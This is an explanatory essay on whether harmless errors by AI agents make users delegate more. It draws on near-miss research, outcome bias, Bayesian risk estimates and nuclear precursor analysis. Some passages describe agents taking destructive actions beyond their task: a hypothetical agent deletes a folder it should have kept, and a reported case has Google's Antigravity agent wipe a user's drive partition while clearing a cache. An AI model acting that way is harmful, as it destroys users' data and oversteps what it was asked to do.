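# Near misses with AI agents: whether harmless errors make users delegate more

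## What counts as a near miss when an AI agent errs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending email, as well as answering questions. Some of the mistakes agents make do no lasting damage. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people who learn of a narrow escape tend to feel safer and then choose the riskier option. Their work did not involve AI, and it is a newer question whether people who delegate work to agents respond the same way.

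In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to tidy a software project, and the agent deletes a folder it should have kept. The user makes backups only occasionally, but the latest happens to be an hour old, so the user copies the folder back and the project is as it was. The next morning, the user has another project to tidy. The user might let the agent run unattended, watch it more closely, or carry on as before.

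There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, uses one close to the definition above: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Delegation means giving an agent authority to act on one's behalf. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out that this authority comes with a good deal of discretion, because people give agents short, vague instructions. "Tidy the project", for example, doesn't specify which folders matter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more strictly, also requiring clear boundaries and a transfer of responsibility and accountability. Few people arrange any of that before asking an agent to tidy a project, so the broader definition of delegation fits everyday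 use better.

Researchers can measure delegation by what users hand over or by how much they check, and the two don't always change together. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether these users had relaxed, depending on whether they counted only approvals or only interruptions.

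### Five reasons why an error does no harm

Dillon and Tinsley define near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, add that the event must have had "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster". An event therefore counts as a near miss if harm was a real possibility and luck was a large part of why it didn't happen.

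Agent errors can be harmless for at least five reasons, and most of these fail one of the two tests. The table uses variations of the folder example to show how they differ.

| Why no harm followed | The folder example | Near miss under Dillon and Tinsley's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The agent deletes the folder; the user's occasional backup happens to be an hour old | Yes |
| A person who was checking | The agent asks permission to delete the folder; the user, who reads every request, refuses | No |
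| A safeguard built for the purpose | The agent tries to delete the folder; a permission rule blocks the command | No |
| Reversal afterwards | The agent deletes the folder; the user restores it from a system that saves a copy every few minutes | No |
| No possible harm | The agent deletes the folder, which held only temporary files that the software rebuilds by itself | No |

The verdicts on checking, safeguards and reversal hold only as far as the protection was dependable. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site of the US government, defines a near miss as an event that caused no injury "but only because of chance". The glossary of the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, has a fuller version of that definition, which counts a lucky intervention as chance. Its example is a nurse who happens to realize that a physician wrote an order in the wrong chart. A user who approves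 most requests unread but happens to glance up in time to stop an error is in the same position. Any error that a person or a safeguard stops before it takes effect is a caught error, but it is a near miss only if it was caught by luck. An error blocked by the permission rule is also a near miss if the rule covered that folder only because a colleague had added it last week for some other purpose.

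Reversal is the hardest of the five to classify, because whether an action can be undone depends on details that users rarely check beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ran controlled experiments with files, databases, web browsers and the version-control program Git. Recovery depended on whether something had captured the earlier state, what had changed since, and how the user tried to restore it. Claude Code can rewind a session to an earlier checkpoint, but according to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints do not track changes made through shell commands, which are an ordinary way to delete a folder. Rewinding also does not restore deleted directories, according to Anthropic's documentation for developers building their own agents. In the folder example, a user who trusted the built-in undo could therefore find that recovery depended entirely on the stray backup.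 The example is both a reverted error (one that took effect and that somebody then undid) and a near miss.

The same sort of mistake can also cause harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing the cache of a single project, deleted a user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

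Users can easily confuse an error that could never have done harm with one that was harmless only by luck, because they see much the same thing in both cases, such as a folder disappearing and nothing bad following. Safety researchers have run into this problem before. According to *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, the World Health Organization's scheme does not separate incidents that carried no risk from close calls. The paper's newer classification gives near misses their own category, on the grounds that reports of them should help people prevent harm. However, it defines a near miss as an incident in which a timely safety intervention, rather than luck, prevented the harm. A dependable permission rule that blocks a deletion would therefore produce a near miss under this definition but not under Dillon and Tinsley's.

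Definitions from work on AI are looser still. The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as any unwanted, unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions. Almost every agent error would qualify, since one can nearly always imagine conditions under which it would have caused a loss. The AI Incident Database's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), includes "near harm" events as well as harmful ones. Broad definitions suit people who collect reports and would rather have too many than too few. The narrow definition is more useful for studying delegation, because it picks out the cases in which a good result is a poor predictor of the next result.

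Near misses in this narrow sense may be a minority of the harmless errors that agents make. Anthropic looked at nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on its public programming interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the figures describe actions in general rather than errors, a Claude model did the classifying, and a particular user may be unable to undo an action that is reversible in principle.

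How people describe a near miss matters too. A resilient framing presents it as a disaster that was avoided ("the backup worked and you lost nothing"), which suggests that the system copes. A vulnerable framing presents the same event as a disaster that almost happened ("without that one backup, the folder would be gone"), which suggests that the system is exposed. The terms come from research on hurricanes and other hazards. Dillon's *Close encounters* reports that people in this research who have the vulnerable version in mind are more likely to take precautions.

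### Judging a decision by its outcome

The agent misreads its instructions in much the same way in each version of the folder example, and the versions differ mainly in what happens next. A user who thinks better of the agent because a backup existed may be showing outcome bias, which means giving an outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of the quality of a decision or system.

Baron and Hershey (1988) first demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, with the odds stated, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had known the same things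 both times. Across seven such pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

The result from twenty students has held up in larger samples. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings were 1.11 points higher after success than after failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, also found higher ratings after success (1.66 against 0.88). This evidence is weaker because the question as printed contains two death rates, 8% and 2%, and the groups may have differed in more than the outcome.

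The words "beyond what the outcome reveals" matter in the definition because an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that it is when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, so they told their students everything the decision-maker knew. Users of agents seldom know that much. A user who doesn't know why the agent picked that folder can reasonably learn something from what happened next, so a change of mind is not by itself a bias.

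### More willing to delegate than whom?

Baron and Hershey also ran an experiment that comes close to delegation. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20 and a black card won nothing. One deck was ordinary, half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. Participants said whether they would let the other student make two more choices at several prices, from gaining $5 for agreeing to losing $5. They answered once before hearing about the other student's choices and again after hearing how two of those choices had turned out.

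Consider the participants who heard that the other student had picked the ordinary deck first and the mystery deck second. Of the 27 who won both times, five became more willing to let the other student decide, none became less willing, and 22 did not move. Of the 26 who lost both times, two became more willing, eight less, and 16 did not move. Leaving aside the people who stayed put, winners and losers differ clearly (p < .01). Against their own earlier answers, however, neither group shows a clear shift. A sign test, which asks whether the moves in one direction outnumber the moves in the other by more than coin-flipping would produce, gives p-values of about 0.06 for the winners and 0.11 for the losers. So did winning make people readier to hand over the choice? Compared with losers, yes. Compared with themselves a few minutes earlier, most winners had not budged. (With so few people moving,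 a small real shift could easily hide in those numbers. When the mystery deck came first, 13 of 29 winners became more willing and only one became less so.)

A claim that harmless errors make users "more willing to delegate" is incomplete without a stated comparison, which could be with the same users before the error, with other users who saw no error, or with users who saw a harmful one. The answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group of users let their agent delete files without asking on 40% of tasks, and the figure is still 40% a month after the folder episode. Over the same month, similar users who saw no error go from 40% to 50% because they get used to the agent. A third group, who also started at 40%, permanently lose a folder and drop to 15%.

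The users who saw a harmless error are as willing to delegate as they were before it. They are 10 points less willing than the users who saw no error, and 25 points more willing than those who lost a folder. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons could truthfully report no effect, a warning effect or a large increase in risk-taking, depending on which one it was. The upward drift among users who saw no error is plausible, given what Anthropic found about experience and approvals. It is a particular problem for before-and-after studies, which can mistake habit for a response to the error.

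Strictly speaking, the near-miss effect means that people who hear of a near miss take fewer precautions than people who hear of none. Outcome bias means that people treat the same mistake more lightly when it turns out to be harmless than when it causes harm. Evidence for one does not establish the other. The users in the invented example treat a harmless error far more lightly than a harmful one, but they are still more careful after the harmless error than if they had seen no error.

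In real studies too, whether a near miss appears to matter can depend on what it is compared with. When Dillon and Tinsley had people rate a project manager, the manager with a near miss scored about the same as one who had succeeded but differently from one who had failed. The surgery experiments have no neutral comparison. Aiyer and colleagues note that neither their study nor the original included people who heard no outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises the rating, failure lowers it, or both.

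## When a harmless error should lower or raise the estimate of risk

A user may be right to relax after a harmless error. The error means the agent probably errs more often than the user thought, but the lack of damage means its errors are probably less dangerous. Whether the user should end up more or less worried depends on which estimate changes more, and that depends on what the user knew beforehand.

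The risk on any one task is the agent's error rate multiplied by the "harm chance", the chance that an error does harm. If an agent errs on one task in 100 and half of its errors do harm, one task in 200 ends in harm, a risk of 0.50%.

### Revising two estimates at once

Users rarely know either figure exactly. The Beta distribution is a common way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. It is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where a value is more plausible. The shape of Beta(a, b) depends on a and b, which work like counts of the times something happened and the times it didn't, and its average is a/(a + b). Beta(1,1) is flat, which suits someone with no idea of the proportion, and its average is 1/2. Beta(1,99) has an average of 1/100 and leaves about a 5% chance that the true proportion is above 3%.

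To update the curve with new evidence, one adds the number of errors to the tally a and the number of error-free tasks to the tally b. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, which multiplies the height of the curve at each value by the probability of the new evidence if that value were correct. The height of Beta(a, b) at x is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹, and the probability of k errors in n tasks is proportional to xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the new curve is Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

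Suppose a user starts with a Beta(1,99) prior for the agent's error rate and a Beta(1,1) prior for the chance that an error causes harm, so the starting risk is 1% × 1/2 = 0.50%. The agent then does 20 tasks and makes one harmless error.

1. The error rate becomes Beta(1 + 1, 99 + 19) = Beta(2,118), with an average of 2/120, or 1.67%.
2. Only the one error is evidence about the harm chance, which becomes Beta(1 + 0, 1 + 1) = Beta(1,2), with an average of 1/3.
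3. The risk is now 1.67% × 1/3 = 0.56%.

(Multiplying the averages is legitimate here because the user's beliefs about the two quantities are independent. Learning how often the agent errs tells this user nothing about how much damage an error does.)

The estimated risk has gone up slightly. It would have gone up much more if the user had already known that half of such errors do harm, because the user would then have learned nothing from the good outcome. It would have fallen if the user had already known that the agent errs on exactly 1% of tasks, because the error itself would then have given the user no new information. The table also includes 20 clean tasks and 20 tasks with one harmful error.

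| What the user sees in 20 tasks | What the user already knows | Error rate | Harm chance | Risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Neither figure | 1/100 = 1.00% | 1/2 | 0.50% |
| No errors | Neither figure | 1/120 = 0.83% | 1/2 | 0.42% |
| One harmless error | Neither figure | 2/120 = 1.67% | 1/3 | 0.56% |
| One harmless error | The harm chance is 50% | 2/120 = 1.67% | 1/2 | 0.83% |
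| One harmless error | The error rate is 1% | 1.00% | 1/3 | 0.33% |
| One harmful error | Neither figure | 2/120 = 1.67% | 2/3 | 1.11% |

The same harmless error can justify a risk estimate from 0.33% to 0.83%, depending on the user's background knowledge. The size of the change also depends on which earlier estimate is used for comparison. For a user who knows neither figure, 0.56% is about a tenth higher than the starting risk but a third higher than the risk after 20 clean tasks.

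A harmless error can leave a user with a lower estimate of risk than no error would, even if the user is not certain of the error rate. For example, a user might start with Beta(10,990) for the error rate, which also has an average of 1% but is equivalent to 1,000 past tasks instead of 100. With the same Beta(1,1) for the harm chance, this user's estimate of risk is 11/1,020 × 1/3 = 0.36% after 20 tasks with one harmless error, and 10/1,020 × 1/2 = 0.49% after 20 clean tasks.

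If a user's beliefs are Beta(a, b) for the error rate and Beta(c, d) for the chance that an error causes harm, replacing one clean task with a harmless error multiplies the estimated risk by (a + 1)/a × (c + d)/(c + d + 1). This is greater than 1 exactly when c + d is greater than a. A harmless error therefore leaves the estimate higher than a clean task would when the user's belief about harm rests on more past errors than their belief about the error rate. By contrast, someone who has read a benchmark of how often an agent fails, but has no idea what its failures lead to, can reasonably feel reassured by a harmless error.

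*Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* (Grilo, 2024) examines how a run of near misses should change the estimate of risk, using years in which the world comes close to a catastrophe. Each near miss lowers the estimated chance that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe. A run of 20 near misses without a catastrophe is about 375,000 times as likely if that chance is 5% as if it is 50%. But each near miss also makes dangerous years look more common, and the overall risk tends to rise. With the numbers used above, the risk is 0.63% after two harmless errors in 20 tasks, 0.71% after five and 0.80% after twenty, with most of the increase coming from the first few.

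### Why safety professionals and the public disagree

The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman uses much the same reasoning to explain why safety staff treat near misses as warnings while nearly everybody else at work treats them as false alarms. Sandman (2014) regards both responses as rational. He suggests that safety professionals think they know, at least roughly, how many near misses there are for each accident, and think the number is low. If there is one accident for every few near misses, more near misses mean more accidents to come. Other people don't know the ratio, so for them every near miss without an accident is evidence that accidents are rare.

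The ratio of harmless to harmful errors determines the harm chance. For example, one harmless error for every harmful one means a harm chance of 50%, which is the case in which the risk rises from 0.50% to 0.83%. The public's reading matches the case in which the risk falls to 0.33%. Sandman gives the example of a driver who looks at a phone, loses concentration for a moment and doesn't crash. Most drivers already know that texting is distracting, so they learn little from having lapsed. But they may not know how dangerous a lapse is, and this one did no harm.

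However, a user who doesn't know the ratio will be reassured by a single harmless error only if they are already fairly sure how often errors happen. The user who knew neither figure still raised their estimate of risk, though to 0.56% rather than 0.83%.

Sandman's other example is a workforce that has almost blown up a tank hundreds of times without ever doing so. These workers have good reason to feel safer than when they started, but mainly because they have gone so long without an explosion. Suppose the user of the agent has watched 2,000 tasks, of which 20 went wrong harmlessly. The estimated risk is then 21/2,100 × 1/22, or about 0.05%, a tenth of where it began. Had all 2,000 tasks gone cleanly, it would be about 0.02%. The harmless errors therefore leave the estimate higher than a clean record would have, even though the user may remember them as the reason for feeling safe.

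Sandman thinks safety professionals are prone to the opposite error, a version of the gambler's fallacy in which they believe that a string of near misses makes an accident "overdue". In the calculation above, the estimated risk rises only because the user learns something about the agent. If the user already knew both figures exactly, the estimate would stay at 0.50% however many near misses occurred.

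Sandman had found no study that tested this explanation. It still matters for experiments, because people who relax after a near miss may be biased or may not know the ratio. An experiment on the near-miss effect can distinguish the two only if it gives participants the odds, as Baron and Hershey did in their work on outcome bias. For the same reason, Sandman advises showing people how often the behavior actually ends in an accident before using a near miss as a warning.

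### When reassurance is a mistake and when it isn't

The user in the folder example was saved by a backup that happened to be an hour old. Suppose that, with this user's habits, a recent backup exists on one day in five. Four out of five such deletions would then lose work, so the harm chance should stay at 80% even though this one was harmless. The risk therefore rises from 1% × 0.8 = 0.80% before the 20 tasks to 1.67% × 0.8 = 1.33% after them. A user who notes only that "the agent slipped and nothing happened" will lower the harm chance without reason. When people can see that luck prevented the harm, and roughly how much luck it took, the event should change only their estimate of how often the agent makes such errors.

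*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a popular airliner on which rare maintenance errors sometimes made the flaps and slats on the front edge of the wing drop on one side during flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical time. Paté-Cornell's team calculated the probability of a drop during takeoff, landing or bad weather, rather than treating the lack of accidents as proof that the fault was harmless, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

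Reassurance is justified when the user learns that something dependable prevented the harm. Suppose a permission rule blocks the deletion, and the user then learns that it also blocked all 50 of its developers' attempts to get past it. With 51 successes and no failures, the harm chance is Beta(1,52), with a mean of 1/53, and the risk falls from 0.50% to about 0.03%. Nearly all of that fall comes from the 50 tests. A user who already knew about them would have started at about 0.02%, so the blocked deletion would raise that user's estimate slightly, to about 0.03%, which is still tiny.

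The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix on the risks of the space shuttle, distinguishes "psychological" confidence, which is a good feeling about a system, from "engineering" confidence, which comes from understanding and testing it. Even test results have limits, because a safety system's probability of failing in an accident generally differs from its probability of failing in normal conditions, as *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out. For example, a permission rule that blocks the obvious delete command may not block a script that deletes the same folder as a side effect.

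Reassurance can also be sound for one kind of work and wrong for the next. Sandman describes nurses who have often broken infection-control rules without anybody falling ill, and who conclude that infection control is forgiving. With most germs they may be right. Ebola is much less forgiving, and in 2014 two nurses at a Dallas hospital caught it from a patient. (Whether they had broken any rules was still an open question when Sandman wrote.)

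The same problem arises when users move agents from small jobs to large ones. If the user whose estimated risk fell from 0.50% to 0.33% moves the agent from a project that would take two hours to rebuild to a database that would take 200, the expected loss per task rises from 36 seconds of work to 40 minutes. The real figure may be higher, because the lower chance of harm may not carry over to jobs where mistakes are harder to undo, since a user can restore a file from a backup but can't unsend an email.

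All of these figures also assume that the user notices every error, which is unlikely. Users can usually still undo the errors they spot early, so the errors they know about will look safer than the rest. For example, an agent might make ten errors in 200 tasks. The user catches five in time and reverses them all, but three of the other five do damage that comes to light months later. From the five known errors, the user would estimate the risk at 6/300 × 1/7, or 0.29%. Counting all ten errors raises the estimate to 11/300 × 4/12, or 1.22%, more than four times as high.

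Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that redundant layers of protection can hide signs of danger, and that the number of voluntary reports from pilots is not a reliable measure of flight safety. In one of Tamuz's hospital examples, pharmacists caught prescribing errors and resolved them by phone with the junior doctors responsible, but did not report the pattern to the doctors or the people who trained them. If one person on a team fixes an agent's errors without telling the others, the team would miss the pattern in the same way.

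Analysts can sometimes correct for missing reports. Paté-Cornell's team did this with anonymous reports from anesthesiologists in Australia. They assumed that doctors reported only 10% of most types of incident, so they counted 80 reports of a disconnected breathing circuit as about 800 disconnections, or roughly seven in every 10,000 operations. The corrected figure depends on the accuracy of that 10%, but using the uncorrected count would mean assuming that doctors reported every disconnection.

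### How engineers turn near misses into risk estimates

Accident precursor analysis is an engineering method for estimating the risk of rare disasters from less serious events that could have led to them. It is most useful when there are too few accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, included near misses in an estimate of how often nuclear reactor cores melt. They used Bayes' theorem to combine this estimate with one from an official safety study, which they treated as one expert's opinion. Researchers have since proposed various formulas for estimating risk from precursors, and Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, compared several in simulations.

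Two short notes by Lewis come closest to the calculation for the agent. In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, Lewis (1984) started from a simplified version of the official estimate and added one observation, that no core had melted so far, which lowered the estimated probability by a factor of two to four. In a second note, Lewis (1984) split the probability of a melt into the chance of a precursor and the chance that the rest of the system then fails, which correspond to the agent's error rate and the chance that an error causes harm. Lewis added the number of precursors to the evidence, and the estimate was still two to four times lower than the starting one. Lewis meant the model only as an illustration, but it shows that the estimated risk can fall despite near misses when the record without an accident is long enough.

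The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the best-known program of this kind since 1979. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), nuclear power plants must by law report certain failures and departures from their licensed conditions, and analysts pick out the events that could have been steps toward core damage. They reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The program still runs on a smaller scale. In 2024, analysts studied 24 of 165 reports as potential precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

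The analysts score each precursor with an event tree, a diagram that begins with a problem, such as a plant losing outside power, and branches at each safety function according to whether it works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of reaching its end. For a failure that happened, analysts enter the chance that operators could not have recovered from it, according to *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, and they enter ordinary probabilities for the other failures that might have happened alongside it. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong.

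A harmless outcome does not lower the score. Suppose a plant loses power and has two independent backup systems available, each of which fails one time in 100. The event scores 1 in 10,000. If one backup is out for repair, the same power loss scores 1 in 100, even if the other backup works and the outcome is the same. Scored this way, the deleted folder would get 0.8, because the deletion had already happened and there was only a one-in-five chance that a recent backup existed.

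Events with the same outcome can get very different scores. Sattison gives the scores of 145 precursors from 1984 to 1986, none of which ended in core damage. One was above 1 in 100 and another four were above 1 in 1,000, while a few were below 1 in a billion. A simple count of near misses would give them all equal weight.

The scores can also show a change in risk when the number of precursors stays the same. Using precursors from 1969 to 1979, the analysts estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in every 430 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, they estimated about once in every 6,250 years. Precursors were no rarer, but each was less dangerous. The analysts attributed this to more reliable systems and added protection after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison warns against reading long-term trends into the program's later reports, because the rules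 for selecting and modeling events kept changing.

All of this depends on nearly complete reporting. The commission stations inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". A person using an agent at home has no comparable reporting system and may not remember last month's harmless errors.

The choice of what to count as a precursor can matter as much as the mathematics. In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a student estimated that the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles created about a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing the vehicle on each flight. Part of their evidence was that maintenance crews had found some tiles with very weak bonds. NASA apparently thought the figure too high, since several flights had gone by without losing a tile, and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles that had come off in flight instead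 of tiles with weak bonds. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, and its loss had done no harm, so the estimate dropped to 1 in 3,000. Then the shuttle lost two more tiles, and the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000.

Paté-Cornell objects that lost tiles were too rare to support a reliable estimate, whereas weak bonds gave evidence of trouble before any tile came off. When a user delegates file work to an agent, an attempt to delete something outside the assigned project might be the equivalent of a weak bond. Such attempts should be more common than lost folders, and the user can count them whether or not a backup exists.

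## Laboratory experiments on how people read near misses

Most of the evidence for the near-miss effect comes from experiments in which people read about a hazard and then choose how much risk to take. Some participants also read about an earlier occasion when luck kept the hazard from causing a disaster. If both groups otherwise have the same information, any difference in their choices is due to the near miss.

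### Space missions

Dillon and Tinsley used this design in 2008, but they first studied how people rate a project manager. The raters, who were students, NASA employees and NASA contractors, scored the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and differently only after a failure.

It isn't obvious which of these ratings is mistaken. If the manager made the same decisions each time, the rating after failure is the one that differs, which is ordinary outcome bias. The near miss matters because it exposes a weakness in the plan that a plain success would leave hidden. Dillon and Tinsley object that raters made so little use of this information that the manager was not held to account, and neither the manager nor the organization learned from the near miss.

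The result also seems to conflict with Sandman's view that safety professionals treat near misses as warnings. But not all of NASA's employees and contractors are safety professionals, and rating a colleague differs from deciding whether a mission is safe to fly.

In the next set of studies, participants took the risk themselves by running a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. The electronic companion to Dillon and Tinsley's paper includes screens from one of these experiments. Both groups saw the same data on failures, and the near-miss group then read just one extra paragraph. Participants entered the rover's operations day by day on a main screen with buttons for further information, and another screen gave estimates of wheel damage. The students' instructions also set out what they could earn, so for them the choice was not purely hypothetical.

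People who had read about a near miss were more likely to choose the riskier option, and Dillon and Tinsley traced this to a lower sense of risk.

### Floods and hurricanes

In the first of two studies in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), participants decided whether to buy flood insurance for a house. Those who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. According to a press release on Newswise, they chose less cover than the others, and some chose none. The effect appeared both among members of the public and among people with a professional or other special interest in risk and natural disasters.

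In the second study, Dillon and colleagues asked participants whether they would evacuate ahead of a hurricane, this time also varying the stated probability that it would do damage. People with near-miss information were still less willing to leave, and the effect was strong.

Researchers outside the original team have found something similar with a real river. Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023), in *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, surveyed 241 people in and around Milan, 151 in areas where the Seveso floods and 90 in places it doesn't reach. The Seveso is a good test because residents know it well, as it flooded Milan 104 times between 1976 and 2016. In autumn 2018, a violent storm flooded much of northern Italy, but the Seveso unexpectedly stayed within its banks.

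Everyone in the survey read about the river and its history of flooding. A random half also read that it had not overflowed in the 2018 storm and saw a photograph of the dry riverbed. These people thought the risk of flooding and the likely damage were lower, and they were less inclined to protect themselves. That held for people in the flood zone as well as for people outside it. (The sample was large enough to detect only a fairly sizable difference between the two areas, so past floods may still have blunted the effect a little.)

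However, the extra text in the Milan survey may have given readers a good reason to worry less. A river that does not flood in one of the worst storms in years might be less dangerous than its history suggests, perhaps because somebody has improved the drainage. Bogani and colleagues attribute the escape to chance, but a resident could not easily know that. The photograph of a dry riverbed might also have reassured readers, whatever the text beside it said.

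### Felt risk and stated risk

Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that people can feel safer without changing their minds about the odds. They separate statistical risk, a probability that someone can calculate or look up, from perceived risk, which is how dangerous a situation feels. They suggest that people judge statistical risk by following rules and perceived risk by association. A storm forecast reminds people of the last storm, which turned out fine, so the new one feels less threatening. A homeowner could then give the correct chance of damage when asked, say 30%, and stay at home anyway.

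In the press release on Newswise, Dillon said that people may acknowledge that an escape depended on chance and still come to see good outcomes as "more of a sure thing".

Telling people the odds should help correct the effect if they relax because they have the odds wrong, but it may not help if they already know the odds and feel safe anyway.

Two findings support the felt-risk explanation. In the rover studies, people with near-miss information saw the situation as less risky but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. In the hurricane study, the effect persisted when the researchers changed the stated probability. The sensible updating described in the previous section should change people's probability estimates, so the first finding in particular seems to count against it.

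Neither finding rules out updating. Participants who have just read a failure rate may repeat it when asked for a probability, whether or not they believe it applies to them. Changing the stated probability doesn't exclude updating either, because someone who treats the forecast and the earlier escape as separate clues would be reassured by the escape at any level of the forecast. For example, a homeowner who reads that 30% of nearby houses will flood, and whose own house stayed dry last time, might reasonably suspect that it stands on slightly higher ground.

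A cleaner test needs a near miss that carries no information at all, in front of people who can see that it carries none.

### When everyone can see the odds

In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) built that test around a roulette wheel, with 160 participants at a laboratory in Essen. The wheel had 18 fields, one of them black. Uninsured players lost 18 units of play money if the wheel stopped on black and nothing otherwise, so the fair price of insurance was 1 unit. A near miss was a stop on a field next to the black one. Since the chance of landing on black was 1 in 18 on every spin, a near miss gave players no information about the next spin.

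In two of the three versions of the game, players valued the insurance privately. Buyers named the most they would pay, the computer drew a price at random, and if the price was no higher than their figure, they bought at that price. Nobody can gain by naming a false figure, so the bids should show what insurance is worth to each person. The players played 18 rounds, and the experimenters paid out one round in euros.

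Near misses did not significantly change these private valuations, as one would expect if people were updating sensibly rather than simply feeling safer after a narrow escape.

The result is less certain than it looks, because each role had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect. In the simplest version, the 16 buyers lowered their bids by about 0.15 units after a near miss. Given the standard error, the true fall could have been as large as 0.4, or about a fifth of a typical bid. The 32 buyers who could see one another's bids raised theirs by about 0.17.

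In the third version, groups of eight traded insurance with each other, and near misses made them more careful. After a near miss, buyers offered 0.26 units (about 20 cents) more (p = 0.025), and sellers asked for 0.14 units more (p = 0.068). Heinrich and colleagues suggest that traders were responding to how they thought other traders would react. That would explain why private valuations did not change, although the market results did not differ significantly from those of the private version in which players saw one another's bids.

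In a second roulette experiment, played for real money, the effect of a near miss depended on its direction (Wu, van Dijk and colleagues, 2017, *On the counterfactual nature of gambling near-misses*). According to Heinrich and colleagues, players became more cautious when the wheel stopped just short of the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just past it. The odds on the next spin are the same in both cases, so the players cannot have been learning anything. This is probably the best evidence here that near misses can change behavior through feeling alone, though the feeling can make people either more or less cautious. Stopping just short may seem like a loss that almost happened, while stopping just past may seem like a loss avoided. Tinsley and colleagues make the same distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses.

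In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) also showed people the odds. Across seven experiments, 841 students played a computer game with 400 rounds. In each round, they picked a house in one of three villages and earned points worth a small cash bonus. One village was safe. In the other two, every house had a 0.9% chance per round of being hit by a disaster that cost hundreds of points. Disasters in one of these villages were rare but hit 90% of its houses, while those in the other were common but hit 9%. A panel on the screen showed these figures throughout.

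A near miss in this game is a round in which a disaster hits other houses in the player's village but not the player's own. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of players who moved house in the next round.

| What had just happened | Village with rare, large disasters | Village with common, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster hit the player's own house | +53 | +45 |
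| It hit neighbors and spared the player | +14 | +8 |
| It hit a different village | No clear change | No clear change |

Players moved a little more after near misses, though they reacted far more strongly to a direct hit. Liang and colleagues call this movement precaution, but moving within a village protected nobody, because every house there carried the same risk. The figures for near misses count such moves together with moves to safety. After their first direct hit, 185 of the 474 players who moved stayed in the same village. Still, players lost points by moving, so the near misses evidently unsettled some of them.

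This game also differs from the rover and insurance studies in that it compares players with their own behavior in the previous round, whereas those studies compare people who heard of a near miss with people who did not. Players did not react to disasters in other villages, so it is unlikely that they were just responding to the surprise.

In most of the studies that find the near-miss effect, people read a story about a hazard and then make a decision. In the studies that find no effect, or a slight move toward caution, people play many rounds for money and can see the odds. Any of these differences could explain the results. Heinrich and colleagues stress that the earlier scenarios were hypothetical, which is truer of the hurricane study than of the students' version of the rover task. How the near miss looks may also matter, since a blackened house next door is a more vivid sign of danger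 than a sentence about a storm that weakened. Users of AI agents almost never see the odds, which makes the story-based studies more relevant to them in that respect. But they also make the same kind of decision repeatedly, with real files at stake, which is closer to the experiments with many rounds for money.

Reactions also fade quickly when decisions repeat. In Liang and colleagues' game, 70% of players moved immediately after their first direct hit, but only 25% moved in the following round and 20% in the one after that. Many later returned to a risky village, which is the only way 261 players could have suffered at least three disasters. An experiment with only one decision, made straight after a near miss, could easily leave this pattern undetected.

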